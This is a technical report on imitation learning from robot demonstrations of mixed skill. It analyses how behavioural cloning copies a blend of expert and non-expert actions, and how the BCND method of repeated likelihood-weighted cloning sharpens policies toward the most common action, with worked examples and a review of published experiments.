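# Weighting noisy demonstrations by the learner's own likelihood, without quality labels

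## Demonstrations of mixed quality and what plain cloning does with them

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing it. The demonstrations take the place of a reward function, a numerical score for good and bad outcomes that the designer would otherwise write. The usual methods assume that the demonstrators were good at the task. But people differ in skill, so a dataset with many contributors mixes skilled demonstrations with clumsy ones, often without labels for which are which.

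The running example in this report comes from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), in which six people steered simulated robot arms with their smartphones. In the Can task, the arm must pick a drink can out of one bin and place it in another. Two operators were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations, 300 in all. The researchers recorded who belonged to which group, which makes the data (part of a collection named robomimic) useful for checking a method afterwards. Without that record, there would be 300 successful demonstrations, some smooth and others full of missed grasps and hesitation, with nothing to show who made each one.

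Inexperienced operators also take longer. On the Can task, the average demonstration lasts 143 steps for the experienced pair, 181 for the adequate pair and 304 for the inexperienced pair. Each pair made a third of the demonstrations, but a learner trains on individual steps, and the experienced pair supplies only about 23% of those while the inexperienced pair supplies about 48%.

### Policies, densities and the cloning objective

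At each step, the robot is in a state s (the positions of its joints, its gripper and the can) and takes an action a (a small movement command). A policy, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, or the probability density if actions are continuous.

The state-action density ρ(s,a) describes how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. The standard definition discounts later steps and scales the total to one. Adding up over actions gives ρ(s), the frequency of the state alone, and dividing one by the other returns the policy:

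π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / ρ(s).

*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2008 theorem by Syed and colleagues showing that this correspondence between policies and densities is one-to-one.

Behavioural cloning (BC), the simplest way to imitate, treats the recordings as a supervised learning problem and picks the policy that maximises the sum of log π(a|s) over all recorded state–action pairs. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) notes that this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between distributions, from the demonstrators' policy to the learned one. When states and actions are few enough to list, *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives the solution as the number of times the demonstrators took action a in state s, divided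 by the number of times they were in s. In states that never occur in the data, the policy gives every action equal probability.

Cloning also comes with a convergence guarantee. Suppose the candidate policies form a finite set Π that contains the policy behind the data. Then, according to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), the squared Hellinger distance (another measure of mismatch) between the clone's trajectories and the demonstrated ones is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n after n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ. The clone therefore converges to whatever policy produced the data, regardless of how skilled that policy is.

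### Two models of the noise

The expert, with policy π_E, is the skilled behaviour we want to recover. Everything else in the dataset is non-expert, with policy π_N. The literature has two main models of how they mix.

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, model a single demonstrator who slips. At each time step, with probability ε, the demonstrator follows some non-expert policy, and otherwise follows the expert. They have in mind a hard task, an awkward controller, a poor view or a distraction. In any given state the demonstrated actions then follow

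(1 − ε) π_E(a|s) + ε π_N(a|s),

where π_N averages over the possible slips. The expert's weight is 1 − ε everywhere.

The other model suits the six operators better. Wu and colleagues, and after them Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, mix the state-action densities:

ρ'(s,a) = α ρ_E(s,a) + (1 − α) ρ_N(s,a).

Here α, the expert share, is the fraction of the data that comes from the expert. An inexperienced operator is inexperienced for the whole demonstration, and so reaches states that an experienced one rarely does. The expert share therefore varies from state to state. Sasaki and Yamashina concede that state-dependent noise is more common in the real world and leave it to future work.

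### Why the clone copies the mixture

Take the density ρ' and ask what perfect cloning does with it. In a state s, the objective is the sum over actions of ρ'(s,a) log π(a|s). Among all policies whose probabilities add up to one, the maximum lies where π(a|s) is proportional to ρ'(s,a), which means π'(a|s) = ρ'(s,a)/ρ'(s). Now write ρ_E(s,a) as ρ_E(s) π_E(a|s), do the same for the non-experts, and divide:

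π'(a|s) = w(s) π_E(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) π_N(a|s),

w(s) = α ρ_E(s) / [α ρ_E(s) + (1 − α) ρ_N(s)].

The weight w(s) is the expert's share of the recorded visits to s. More data of the same kind only makes the clone copy this blend more exactly.

An invented example shows how much w(s) can differ from α. Suppose experts supply 60% of the steps, so α = 0.6, and that 1% of expert steps and 4% of non-expert steps occur in a state where the gripper has come down slightly to one side of the can. Then w(s) = 0.006/(0.006 + 0.016), or about 0.27. In this state, suppose experts back off and realign with probability 0.9 and grasp at once with probability 0.1, while non-experts realign with probability 0.2 and grasp with probability 0.8. The clone realigns with probability 0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.2 ≈ 0.39 and grasps with probability 0.61, so its most likely action here is the non-experts' mistake, even though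 experts supplied most of the data.

Equation 7 in Tangkaratt and colleagues has the same form as the formula given here, except that its weights depend on both the state and the action, with αρ_E(s,a)/ρ'(s,a) in place of αρ_E(s)/ρ'(s). That cannot be right as printed, because with the numbers above the two action probabilities would be 0.64 and 0.77, which add up to 1.41 instead of 1. It looks like a slip of notation, and it does not affect their later proofs, which work with the densities. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, give the version with weights that depend only on the state.

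Because of the one-to-one correspondence, a perfect clone has ρ' as its own state-action density, so its expected discounted reward is α times the expert's plus (1 − α) times the non-experts', which is the average for the data. Real clones can do worse, because small errors carry them into states that the data do not cover. Zhan and colleagues trained two policies to cross a 10 × 10 grid quickly while making any clone of the pair slow. With one point deducted per step, the pair averaged −15.27, its clone −45.18, and an optimal policy −9. The averaging result assumes discounted rewards and no time limit, whereas these scores count raw steps up to a limit of 100, which may explain why the clone scored below the pair's average. Human operators do not choose their mistakes to hinder a learner, so the example probably overstates the danger in ordinary data.

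Another departure from the formula matters more in practice, which is that many implementations of BC output a single action and minimise squared error, including the plain version in Mandlekar and colleagues and the baseline in Tangkaratt and colleagues. A perfectly fitted clone of this kind returns the mean of the mixture. If one group passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the mean goes through the middle, which nobody demonstrated. Mandlekar and colleagues found that replacing a multi-peaked action distribution with a single output lowered success on the six-operator data, with a relative drop of 58% on a two-armed task.

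Their measurements show that mixing in worse demonstrations can hurt, but less consistently than the theory suggests. Plain BC succeeded on Can in 83.3% of trials after training on the experienced pair's 100 demonstrations, and in 76.0% after the inexperienced pair's 100 were added. On Square, where the arm must fit a nut over a rod, the same addition lowered its success rate from 58.7% to 46.7%. But a recurrent version of BC, whose policy also takes earlier steps into account, improved on Square from 66.0% to 73.3% with the same extra data. These figures are averages over three training runs, each scored at its best checkpoint. Clumsy demonstrations evidently still contain information about the task, perhaps because they include recoveries that a fluent operator never needs.

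*CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a diffusion policy, which generates actions by removing noise step by step, trained on selected parts of the Square data. Of the 75 shortest demonstrations, a quarter of the total, 60 were higher-skill. A policy trained on these 75 succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a random quarter and 79.7% for all 300. None of the selections tested beat the full data by a statistically significant margin. Discarding demonstrations to remove bad actions can therefore hurt performance substantially, which is some reason to prefer methods that keep every demonstration and change its weight.

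### What a quality label would supply

If someone had graded the data, the expert's policy could be recovered exactly. Wu and colleagues define a confidence score r(s,a) as the probability that a given pair came from the expert. By Bayes' rule the expert's density is r(s,a) ρ'(s,a)/α, so weighting each recorded pair by its score recovers the expert's policy. In the misaligned-gripper state, realigning has a score of about 0.63 and grasping about 0.04. Multiplying the clone's 0.39 and 0.61 by these scores and rescaling gives the expert's 0.9 and 0.1. Rankings, the other common label, order whole demonstrations by performance but give no probability for any single action. Both kinds of label take human time. Wu and colleagues argue that scoring is easier than performing, since a basketball fan can judge a play that he could not make, and their methods need scores for only a small part of the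 data. They still accept that labelling can be costly, and Sasaki and Yamashina count both annotation and the manual removal of bad demonstrations as a significant human effort. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), a paper on choosing robot data, describes such curation as still largely manual and expensive. Quality labels are also an imperfect guide to which data will train the best policy. In the experiments of *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the selection method that collected the best demonstrations by robomimic's own quality labels did not always produce the best policy.

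### The learner's own likelihood as a stand-in

The methods in this report try to work without a grader's scores. The idea is to replace the missing score for a pair (s,a) with an own-likelihood weight, π(a|s), which is the probability that the learner's current or previous policy gives to the recorded action. BCND, by Sasaki and Yamashina, clones the data repeatedly with these weights. RIL-Co, by Tangkaratt and colleagues, uses classifiers trained alongside the policy to assess each pair.

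A likelihood measures how common an action is, as far as the learner can tell, not how skilled it is. It can stand in for a confidence score only if the expert's way of acting is the common one, which is the expert-dominance assumption. This assumption can hold in one state of a dataset and fail in another. For example, the dataset with the misaligned gripper could also include a second state, an open approach to the can with ten possible directions of movement. Non-experts again make most of the visits (70%), but they spread evenly over all ten directions, while experts take the direct one with probability 0.91 and each of the others with probability 0.01.

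| State | Recorded action | Own-likelihood weight | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned gripper | Back off and realign | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Misaligned gripper | Grasp at once | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Open approach | Direct path | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Open approach | Any one of the other nine | 0.07 | 0.04 |

During the open approach, the learner's likelihood ranks the actions in the same order as a grader would. When the gripper is misaligned, the likelihood ranks them in the opposite order, so weighting the demonstrations by it would make the learner grasp even more often than the plain clone does.

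Authors in this field use "dominance" in two senses. Tangkaratt and colleagues require α, a single number for the whole dataset, to lie between 0.5 and 1, so that the expert supplies more than half of the data. The condition for BCND concerns the mode, the action with the highest probability or density in a given state. In each state, the highest peak of the mixture must lie nearer to the expert's mode than to a non-expert's. Sasaki and Yamashina list failure of this condition as a limitation of their method.

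Neither condition implies the other. In the misaligned gripper example, experts are the majority in the dataset, but the peak in that state is a non-expert action. In the open approach, the peak is an expert action even though experts made only 30% of the visits. Even an expert majority within a state does not guarantee an expert peak. If experts make 60% of the visits to a state but divide evenly between two equally good grasps, each grasp receives a probability of 0.3, while a single bad action that all the non-experts take receives 0.4.

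With continuous actions, the location of the highest peak depends on how consistent each demonstrator is as much as on how much data each contributes. If the expert's commands along one axis have a standard deviation of 0.2, and those of a non-expert who holds still have a standard deviation of 0.02, their densities peak at about 2 and 20. The non-expert then produces the taller peak with only a tenth of the data (0.1 × 20 = 2 against 0.9 × 2 = 1.8).

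For the six operators, whether the expert holds a majority depends on who counts as the expert and whether we count demonstrations or steps. If the experienced and adequate pairs together are the expert, they made 67% of the Can demonstrations but only about 52% of the steps. If only the experienced pair qualifies, it made 23% of the steps and fails the majority condition. We can't tell from either count whether its actions still form the highest peaks.

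## Repeated cloning weighted by the previous policy

Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations (BCND), Sasaki and Yamashina's method, first trains a policy on the data by ordinary behavioral cloning. It then weights each recorded action by the probability the policy gives it, clones again with those weights, and repeats. The method relies on the highest peaks of the data distribution belonging to the expert. The policy never has to act in the environment during training.

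### The algorithm

BCND puts a weight in front of each term of the plain cloning objective and maximises the sum of

R(s,a) log π(a|s).

The letter R comes from the authors, who also interpret the weight as a reward. Their Algorithm 1 runs as follows:

1. Give every recorded pair a weight of 1.
2. Split the data into K separate parts.
3. For each part, create a new policy network and train it on that part alone. Each training step draws a small batch of pairs, multiplies the gradient of log π_k(a|s) by the pair's weight, averages over the batch and moves the network's parameters uphill.
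4. Average the K policies: π(a|s) = [π_1(a|s) + … + π_K(a|s)] / K.
5. Replace the weight of every recorded pair by π(a|s), the probability or density that the averaged policy gives it.
6. Go back to step 3 with new networks. After M rounds, output the averaged policy.

In the main experiments, K and M are both 5. The data is split only once, so the third network, for example, trains on the same fifth in every round. The parts influence one another through the weights, which come from the average of all five networks. Every round starts with fresh networks, so only the weights carry over from one round to the next.

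For continuous actions, each network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution. The variances are learned too, but they are the same in every state. The weights are then densities, and these can be tiny when actions have many dimensions. With a standard deviation of 1 in each of eight dimensions, for example, the peak density is only about 0.0006. To keep small weights from slowing the training down, Sasaki and Yamashina multiply the learning rate of 0.0001 by

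η = K / [sum over k of π_k,old(μ_k(s)|s)],

where μ_k(s) is the mean action of the k-th old policy. This is one divided by the average height of the old policies' peaks. Multiplied by η, every weight lies between 0 and 1, and it is close to 1 only if the recorded action lies near the peak. The correction may matter less than it seems to. Their optimiser, Adam, already divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a factor common to all the weights would largely cancel, and η would mainly change the length of the steps.

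The paper says the method takes K × M times as much computation as plain cloning, or 25 times with its settings. This is right if each network gets as many training steps as a single clone would. But the networks train for 500 epochs, and if an epoch means one pass over a network's own fifth of the data, the five networks together take about as many steps as one clone, so the total is closer to five times the computation of plain cloning.

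### Four assumptions and a lower bound

Sasaki and Yamashina state four assumptions before they introduce the algorithm.

The first assumption is that the expert is optimal. No other policy earns more over an episode, or would earn more than the expert in the states that any other policy visits, and the expert does at least as well in its own states as in those of any other policy. The second is the slip model from the previous section, with a small slip probability ε. The third is that the expected reward at any step after the first slip is at least zero, while before it the reward is a mixture of the expert's, with weight 1 − ε, and the non-experts', with weight ε. In the paper, this assumption is also taken to imply that the data contain states in which the demonstrator sometimes acted well and sometimes slipped. The fourth is that the expected reward per step never rises during an episode.

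From these they derive a lower bound on the total reward of a clone over T steps. The bound is the reward the clone would earn in the demonstrator's states, multiplied by

(1/T) [1 + (1 − ε') + (1 − ε')² + … + (1 − ε')^(T−1)],

where ε' is the slip probability plus whatever error the cloning adds. The factor shrinks quickly. For an episode of 1,000 steps, it is about 0.1 if ε' is 1% and about 0.01 if ε' is 10%. The authors conclude that slips in the data largely cancel the benefit of cloning. But a low lower bound only means that the argument guarantees little. The clone may still do well, for instance if it can recover from a slip, which the third assumption gives it almost no credit for. The fourth assumption also fails for a task like Can if the reward comes only when the can lands in the right bin.

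The four assumptions explain why a learner would benefit from copying fewer slips. Showing that BCND copies fewer also requires the condition on the mode from the previous section, which none of the assumptions guarantees.

### Each round raises the data to a higher power

"Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations" justifies BCND in two ways, first as a form of weighted sampling. In any state, the old policy's action probabilities add up to one, so they can serve as weights for resampling the recorded actions. Frequent actions come up even more often in the resampled set, and a policy fitted to that set moves towards them.

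How far it moves is easy to work out for an idealised learner. Take a single state, let p_data(a) be the share of action a among the recorded actions there, and suppose the policy can represent any set of probabilities. Plain cloning then returns p_data. With a weight in front of each term, the same derivation gives probabilities proportional to p_data(a) R(a). In BCND the weight is the previous policy, so

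p_{k+1}(a) ∝ p_data(a) · p_k(a).

The first round has equal weights and gives p_1 = p_data. The second gives a policy proportional to p_data², the third to p_data³, and in general

p_k(a) ∝ p_data(a)^k.

If one action is 1.5 times as common as another in the data, it is 1.5⁵ (about 7.6) times as likely after five rounds. This effect is called sharpening, because the policy concentrates more and more on its most likely actions. In the limit, all the probability goes to the most common action, or is split equally between actions that tie for most common.

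*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for language models fine-tuned with token weights equal to the model's own current probabilities (a method known as DFT). A language model starts from a pretrained distribution p_0, so the formula has an extra factor, and after k steps the probabilities are proportional to p_0 · p_data^k. BCND's equal starting weights correspond to a uniform p_0, which drops out. The proof that all probability ends up on the mode assumes that the mode is unique, that the initial model gives it some probability, and that every optimisation step reaches its optimum. The last assumption is a strong idealisation when a step is a single gradient update, and a milder one for BCND, which trains new networks for hundreds of epochs in each round.

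The table shows the formula's results for four actions. The first two each have only one alternative, and the other two come from the invented states in the previous section. All the percentages are calculated rather than measured.

| Action | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the data, one rival | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| 45% of the data, one rival | 45% | 40% | 35% | 31% | 27% |
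| Realigning the misaligned gripper | 39% | 29% | 21% | 15% | 10% |
| Direct path on the open approach | 34% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 99.6% |

When the gripper is misaligned, BCND would reinforce the non-experts' mistake until the robot grasped right away nine times out of ten. On the open approach, it would learn the expert's path almost immediately.

In that state, however, the expert takes the direct path with probability 0.91. The policy's probability of taking it exceeds this value in round three and keeps rising, so even when BCND succeeds, it moves toward the expert's most likely action rather than the expert's policy. This is harmless or even helpful for a robot with one best movement in each state. If the expert has good reason to vary its actions, more rounds make the imitation worse, and without labels nothing in the data indicates when to stop.

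The recursion also works against an expert who divides evenly between good options. In the previous section's example of two good grasps and one bad action, the combined share of the good grasps falls from 60% to 32% after five rounds.

The weights change how much each state counts, as well as each action. In the second round, a visit to a state where everyone acts alike carries an average weight of 1. The average is 0.52 for a state with a 60/40 split and 0.17 for the open approach. A perfectly flexible policy would be unaffected by these differences between states, because it could fit each state separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so a heavily weighted state can pull the fit away from a lightly weighted one. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, likewise describe BCND as a method that follows the demonstrators where they are consistent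 and ignores actions with high variability. But demonstrators may also vary because a state is difficult, and the learner needs the most guidance in those states.

### Repetition, not forward KL, finds the mode

Sasaki and Yamashina instead attribute the first step towards the expert to "mode seeking properties of the forward KL divergence", the mismatch measure that cloning minimises. Forward KL is usually described as mode covering, the opposite. It becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to something that occurs in the data, so minimising it pushes the policy to spread over everything the demonstrators did. Reverse KL, which swaps the roles of policy and data, lets a policy concentrate on one mode and leave out the others.

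In the idealised case, a single round of cloning turns a 60/40 split in the demonstrations into a 60/40 policy, with no mode seeking. Each later round also minimises a forward KL divergence and reproduces its target, but the target changes from p_data to p_data² to p_data³, so repetition concentrates the policy on the mode.

The policies in BCND's continuous tasks are Gaussians, which cannot represent two separate peaks, so this case needs its own calculation. Suppose that in some state the only recorded actions are +1 and −1, with a share q at +1. The Gaussian with the highest likelihood has the same mean and variance as the data:

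μ = 2q − 1, σ² = 4q(1 − q).

For q = 0.6, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.98. The fitted policy peaks at 0.2, which is closer to +1 than to −1, so the paper's claim that the policy's mode starts out nearer to the more common action is correct. However, the peak is at 0.2 because the fit averages the data.

Now weight each action by its density under this Gaussian. The density at +1 divided by the density at −1 is exp(2μ/σ²). Let L be the log-odds of +1, ln[q/(1 − q)]. Then μ = tanh(L/2) and σ² = 1/cosh²(L/2), so 2μ/σ² equals 2 sinh(L/2) cosh(L/2), which is sinh(L). The log-odds after the next reweighting are therefore

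L' = L_data + sinh(L).

For the fully flexible policy, the rule is L' = L_data + L. A Gaussian with a fitted variance sharpens faster because its rule has sinh(L) in place of L, and sinh(L) is further from zero for any nonzero L. Starting from 60%, the Gaussian's weighted share of +1 rises to 69%, 79%, 90% and 99% over the next four rounds, while the flexible policy's reaches 88%. The Gaussian's fitted mean rises from 0.2 to 0.98, and its standard deviation falls from 0.98 to 0.19. An action that starts at 45% falls to 24% with the Gaussian and 27% with the flexible policy. These figures are also calculated from the formula.

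BCND's actual Gaussians share their variances across states, which can make the majority action take over even faster. Suppose the demonstrators agree closely in most states, so that the shared standard deviation is 0.3. In a state with a 60/40 split, the fitted mean is still 0.2, but the density ratio is now exp(2 × 0.2/0.09), or about 85. A single reweighting then raises the majority action's share from 60% to 99%. How strongly BCND favors a narrow majority in one state can therefore depend on how much the demonstrators disagree in other states.

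"Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations" compares its method, BCND, to mean shift, a 1975 procedure for finding the peaks of a distribution. Mean shift starts from some point, averages the data with weights that fall off with distance from it, moves to that average and repeats. For a single Gaussian with a fixed variance, BCND does the same calculation, starting from the mean of the data. The calculation climbs to a peak uphill from its starting point, which is not always the highest peak.

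This matters when the mean lies near a less common action. Suppose demonstrators approaching an obstacle steer left (−1) 30% of the time, go straight (0) 34% and steer right (+1) 36%. The mode is +1, but the mean is 0.06. With a Gaussian whose variance is refitted each round, the weighted share of going straight rises to 66% after five rounds, while that of steering right falls to 24%. A flexible policy would have slightly favoured steering right. An average of five Gaussians could keep several peaks, but with enough data in each part, the five would have nearly the same mean and behave much like one. A Gaussian policy therefore may not favour the expert's action even when that action has the highest peak.

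Sasaki and Yamashina illustrate the procedure with an example that has an expert peak and a non-expert peak along one action dimension, with ε = 0.4. They show the fitted policy after 1, 5, 10 and 15 rounds, but their experiments stop after five rounds.

### The weight as a reward

The second justification treats the old policy's density as a reward for taking an action. Sasaki and Yamashina point out that their objective then has the same form as in off-policy actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns from actions chosen by another policy, except that their objective ignores all future rewards. On this reading, BCND trains the new policy to collect a reward that is highest near the expert's mode.

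The match is not exact, however, because off-policy actor-critic also multiplies each term by a ratio of two policies' probabilities, to correct for the actions having come from a different policy. The paper omits this ratio and notes that popular algorithms such as DDPG make a similar approximation. But the ratio makes a considerable difference here. In the state with the 60/40 split, a learner that maximised the expected reward would switch entirely to the majority action after one round. Without the ratio, the optimum is the normalised product of data and weight, which gives the majority action 69%. The reward is also just the clone's own density, so it adds no information about the task beyond what is in the data.

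The rest of the argument explains why BCND averages K policies. The logarithm is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average:

(1/K) [log π_1(a|s) + … + log π_K(a|s)] ≤ log { [π_1(a|s) + … + π_K(a|s)] / K }.

No weight is negative, so the inequality still holds after multiplying both sides by the weight R(s,a) and summing over the data. The averaged policy therefore scores at least as high on the objective as its members do on average. This is a sound reason to use an ensemble, but it would also hold if every weight were 1. The inequality does not guarantee that the averaged policy scores higher than the best member, or that a higher score brings the policy closer to the expert.

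### The 2021 experiments

Sasaki and Yamashina tested BCND on four locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each task they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and then corrupted its demonstrations, replacing the expert's action at each step with probability ε. They tried three kinds of replacement: a uniformly random action between −1 and 1 in each dimension, the expert's own action plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a constant action of zero. They varied ε from 0 to 0.5 and the dataset size from 5,000 to 100,000 state–action pairs. They scaled the scores so that the expert gets 1 and a uniformly random policy gets 0, and averaged them over five runs.

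BCND did much better than a single plain clone on all four tasks. An average of five plain clones also beat the single clone by a wide margin, but more data hardly improved it. In a test with uniform noise and ε = 0.3, BCND's scores rose towards the expert's as the dataset grew. In an ablation, the weights and the averaging both contributed, but the score on Walker2d reached only 0.36 with 50,000 pairs. Results were weaker when the replacement action was always zero, a mistake that forms its own sharp peak. BCND also scored well above plain cloning on four simpler tasks with discrete actions (CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and LunarLander) when the mistakes were random.

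The method works best when the noise is uniform. The random actions average out to zero, so they pull a Gaussian clone towards zero, and more data alone would never remove this bias. Reweighting removes most of it. With ε = 0.3, for example, an expert command of 0.8 becomes a mean of 0.56. If the expert's commands vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, refitting with the clone's densities as weights raises the mean to about 0.71 in the second round and 0.77 in the third (again a calculation, for one state and one action dimension).

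A second experiment compared BCND with five methods that, unlike BCND, could practise in the environment. Three of them also had quality labels. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can no longer tell its behaviour from the demonstrations. DRIL uses disagreement within an ensemble to keep the learner near the demonstrated states. Wu and colleagues' IC-GAIL and 2IWIL use confidence scores, and T-REX learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. The table gives average returns on the same scale as before.

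| Method | Labels | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCND | none | 1.055 | 1.093 | 1.003 |
| 2IWIL | confidence scores | 1.042 | 1.024 | 1.223 |
| IC-GAIL | confidence scores | 0.631 | 0.941 | 1.233 |
| T-REX | rankings | 0.586 | near 0 | 0.441 |
| DRIL | none | 1.071 | near 0 | 0.910 |
| GAIL | none | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

Only BCND and 2IWIL reached the expert's level on all three tasks, which is impressive for BCND because it had neither labels nor practice. However, the confidence scores used by IC-GAIL and 2IWIL were crude, and finer ones might have helped both methods. A demonstration scored 1 if its ε was 0 and 0 otherwise, so one with 5% slips got the same score as pure noise. The paper also lists ε = 0.05 as the lowest level in the data, in which case no demonstration could have scored 1, though there may have been a clean set that it did not list.

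The data for this comparison pooled 10,000 pairs at each value of ε from 0.05 to 1.0 in steps of 0.05. The average ε was 0.525, so the expert supplied only about 47.5% of the actions, yet BCND matched the expert.

It could do so because the other actions were uniformly random, with a density of 0.5 everywhere in each dimension. If the expert's commands have a standard deviation of 0.2, their density peaks at about 2, four times as high. Over Ant's eight action dimensions, the ratio grows to four to the power of eight, or about 65,000, so a slight shortage of expert data does not change which peak is higher. Human beginners rarely press buttons at random, and a shared habit, such as grasping too early, would concentrate their actions and give them a higher peak than uniform noise.

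### Later re-runs by other groups

Several groups have since used BCND as a baseline. Their comparisons cover kinds of noise that the original experiments did not, but they call for some caution because researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its competitors.

Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, included the average of five plain clones, which separates the effect of the weights from the effect of averaging. They added Gaussian noise independently to each recorded state and each recorded action, with a probability of 0.4 in HandRotate, where a robot hand turns a block, and 0.2 in the other tasks. The table shows success rates for the first three tasks and total reward for Walker, with standard deviations.

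| Task | Single clone | Average of five clones | BCND |
|---|---|---|---|
| FetchPick | 44.4% ± 11.0 | 51.4% ± 6.7 | 52.9% ± 12.7 |
| FetchPush | 68.0% ± 4.8 | 72.3% ± 3.2 | 71.0% ± 18.0 |
| HandRotate | 45.6% ± 6.2 | 51.0% ± 4.3 | 55.0% ± 4.5 |
| Walker | 4,457 ± 1,051 | 5,171 ± 395 | 5,145 ± 740 |

BCND beat the plain average on two tasks and trailed it on two, and only its gain on HandRotate was close to the size of the spread. On FetchPush, its results varied more than five times as much as those of the plain average. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noisy samples that distort the weights early in training. Their own method, which identifies suspicious samples and repairs them with a diffusion model, reached 91.8% on FetchPick when they also averaged five policies.

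The type of noise probably explains much of this. Noise that is symmetric around the expert's action doesn't change the average action, so a Gaussian clone has no bias for the weights to remove. Noise in the states is harder still for BCND. The dataset may pair the expert's exact action with the wrong state, and lowering the pair's weight discards a good action without correcting the state. With a corruption probability of 0.2, the state and action are both clean in 64% of pairs, and with 0.4, in only 36%.

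Sagheb and Losey tested this more directly by giving simulated demonstrators different kinds of noise in three tasks: crossing an intersection, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a racing car. Their method, Counter-BC, also uses the learner's likelihood, but to weight all the actions within a certain distance of the recorded one. The weights for each recorded pair add up to one, so Counter-BC never discounts a demonstration as a whole. Counter-BC did better than BCND on average. BCND did better only in some of the tests where the demonstrator usually took the optimal action and occasionally a noisy one, which Sagheb and Losey explain by the optimal action being the most common one in those tests.

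In their other tests, noise affected every action. The power formula shows why BCND helps little in these cases. If the noise is uniform around the ideal action, the density is flat there, and raising it to any power leaves it flat. If the noise is Gaussian, raising the density to the power k divides the variance by k but does not move the centre. A policy that samples its actions then acts less erratically, but its average action does not improve.

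The researchers also used demonstrations from real people. Twenty students steered the three simulated systems and then played air hockey through a robot arm, and the Can data came from robomimic's six operators. Counter-BC did better than BCND on average across the simulated tasks, including Can, and outperformed it in air hockey. The significance tests for the simulated tasks compare Counter-BC with each of the other methods, but not BCND with plain cloning, so they do not establish whether BCND's weights helped or hurt on the six operators' data.

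BCND's best and worst results outside the original paper both come from *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2023). The study compared BCND with a plain clone of the same data on nine simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, and classed only the top 20% of episodes by reward as good. BCND earned more than the clone on eight of the nine tasks, often by a wide margin, with 157 against 76 on walking and 257 against 139 on humanoid running. Good episodes were a small minority by this definition, so BCND does not seem to need a majority of good data to improve on cloning. Its scores on walking and humanoid running were still well below the 377 and 461 reached by the paper's own method, which had a small set of labelled expert data to work from.

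The other nine tasks came from CausalWorld, a set of robot manipulation problems in which Sun and colleagues trained under one range of physical conditions and tested under another. BCND had a lower return than the plain clone on seven of them. On the tower-building task, its return was 139, compared with the clone's 785. They suggest that data from the first set of conditions are in effect low-quality data for the second, and that errors then accumulate across BCND's ensemble. Sharpening may also make the results worse, because repeated weighting removes the demonstrators' actions that are uncommon in the training conditions, and some of those may be the ones that still work when conditions change.

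## Own-likelihood weights as a robust loss

BCND holds its weights fixed for a whole round of training. Suppose instead that the learner recomputes the weight on each recorded action at every gradient step. Since ∇ log π(a|s) = ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s), multiplying by the weight gives

π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = ∇π(a|s).

The left side is a step of cloning with an own-likelihood weight, and the right side is the gradient of the probability itself. A learner that refreshes its weights at every step therefore maximises the average probability of the recorded actions, or equivalently minimises the loss −π(a|s), whereas plain cloning maximises the average log-probability. BCND follows a different path within each round, but for a single network, the gradient of the average probability is still zero at any policy that another round would leave unchanged.

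If the policy's probability for a recorded action falls from 1% to 0.01%, the log loss rises by 4.6, while the loss −π rises by only 0.0099. A learner that maximises average probability can therefore assign almost no probability to a rare action with little increase in its loss.

### The most frequent action wins

With discrete actions, this loss is already familiar from research on classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) studies the mean absolute error. Here, that is the sum of the absolute differences between the policy's k action probabilities and a vector with a one for the recorded action and zeros elsewhere. The recorded action contributes 1 − π(a|s), and the other actions' probabilities also add up to 1 − π(a|s), so the loss is 2 − 2π(a|s).

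Summed over all k possible labels, the mean absolute error is 2k − 2 for every policy, which makes it a symmetric loss. Cross-entropy, the usual name for −log π in classification, is not symmetric, because its sum grows without limit as any probability approaches zero.

It takes only a few lines to find the best policy under this loss. Let p(a) be the share of action a among the recorded actions in a state. The expected loss is

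2 − 2 [sum over a of p(a) π(a|s)].

The sum in brackets is an average of the shares, weighted by the policy's probabilities. It cannot exceed the largest share, and it equals that share only if the policy puts all its probability on the most frequent action (or divides it among actions that tie). Minimising the loss therefore directly gives the limit that BCND approaches over repeated rounds.

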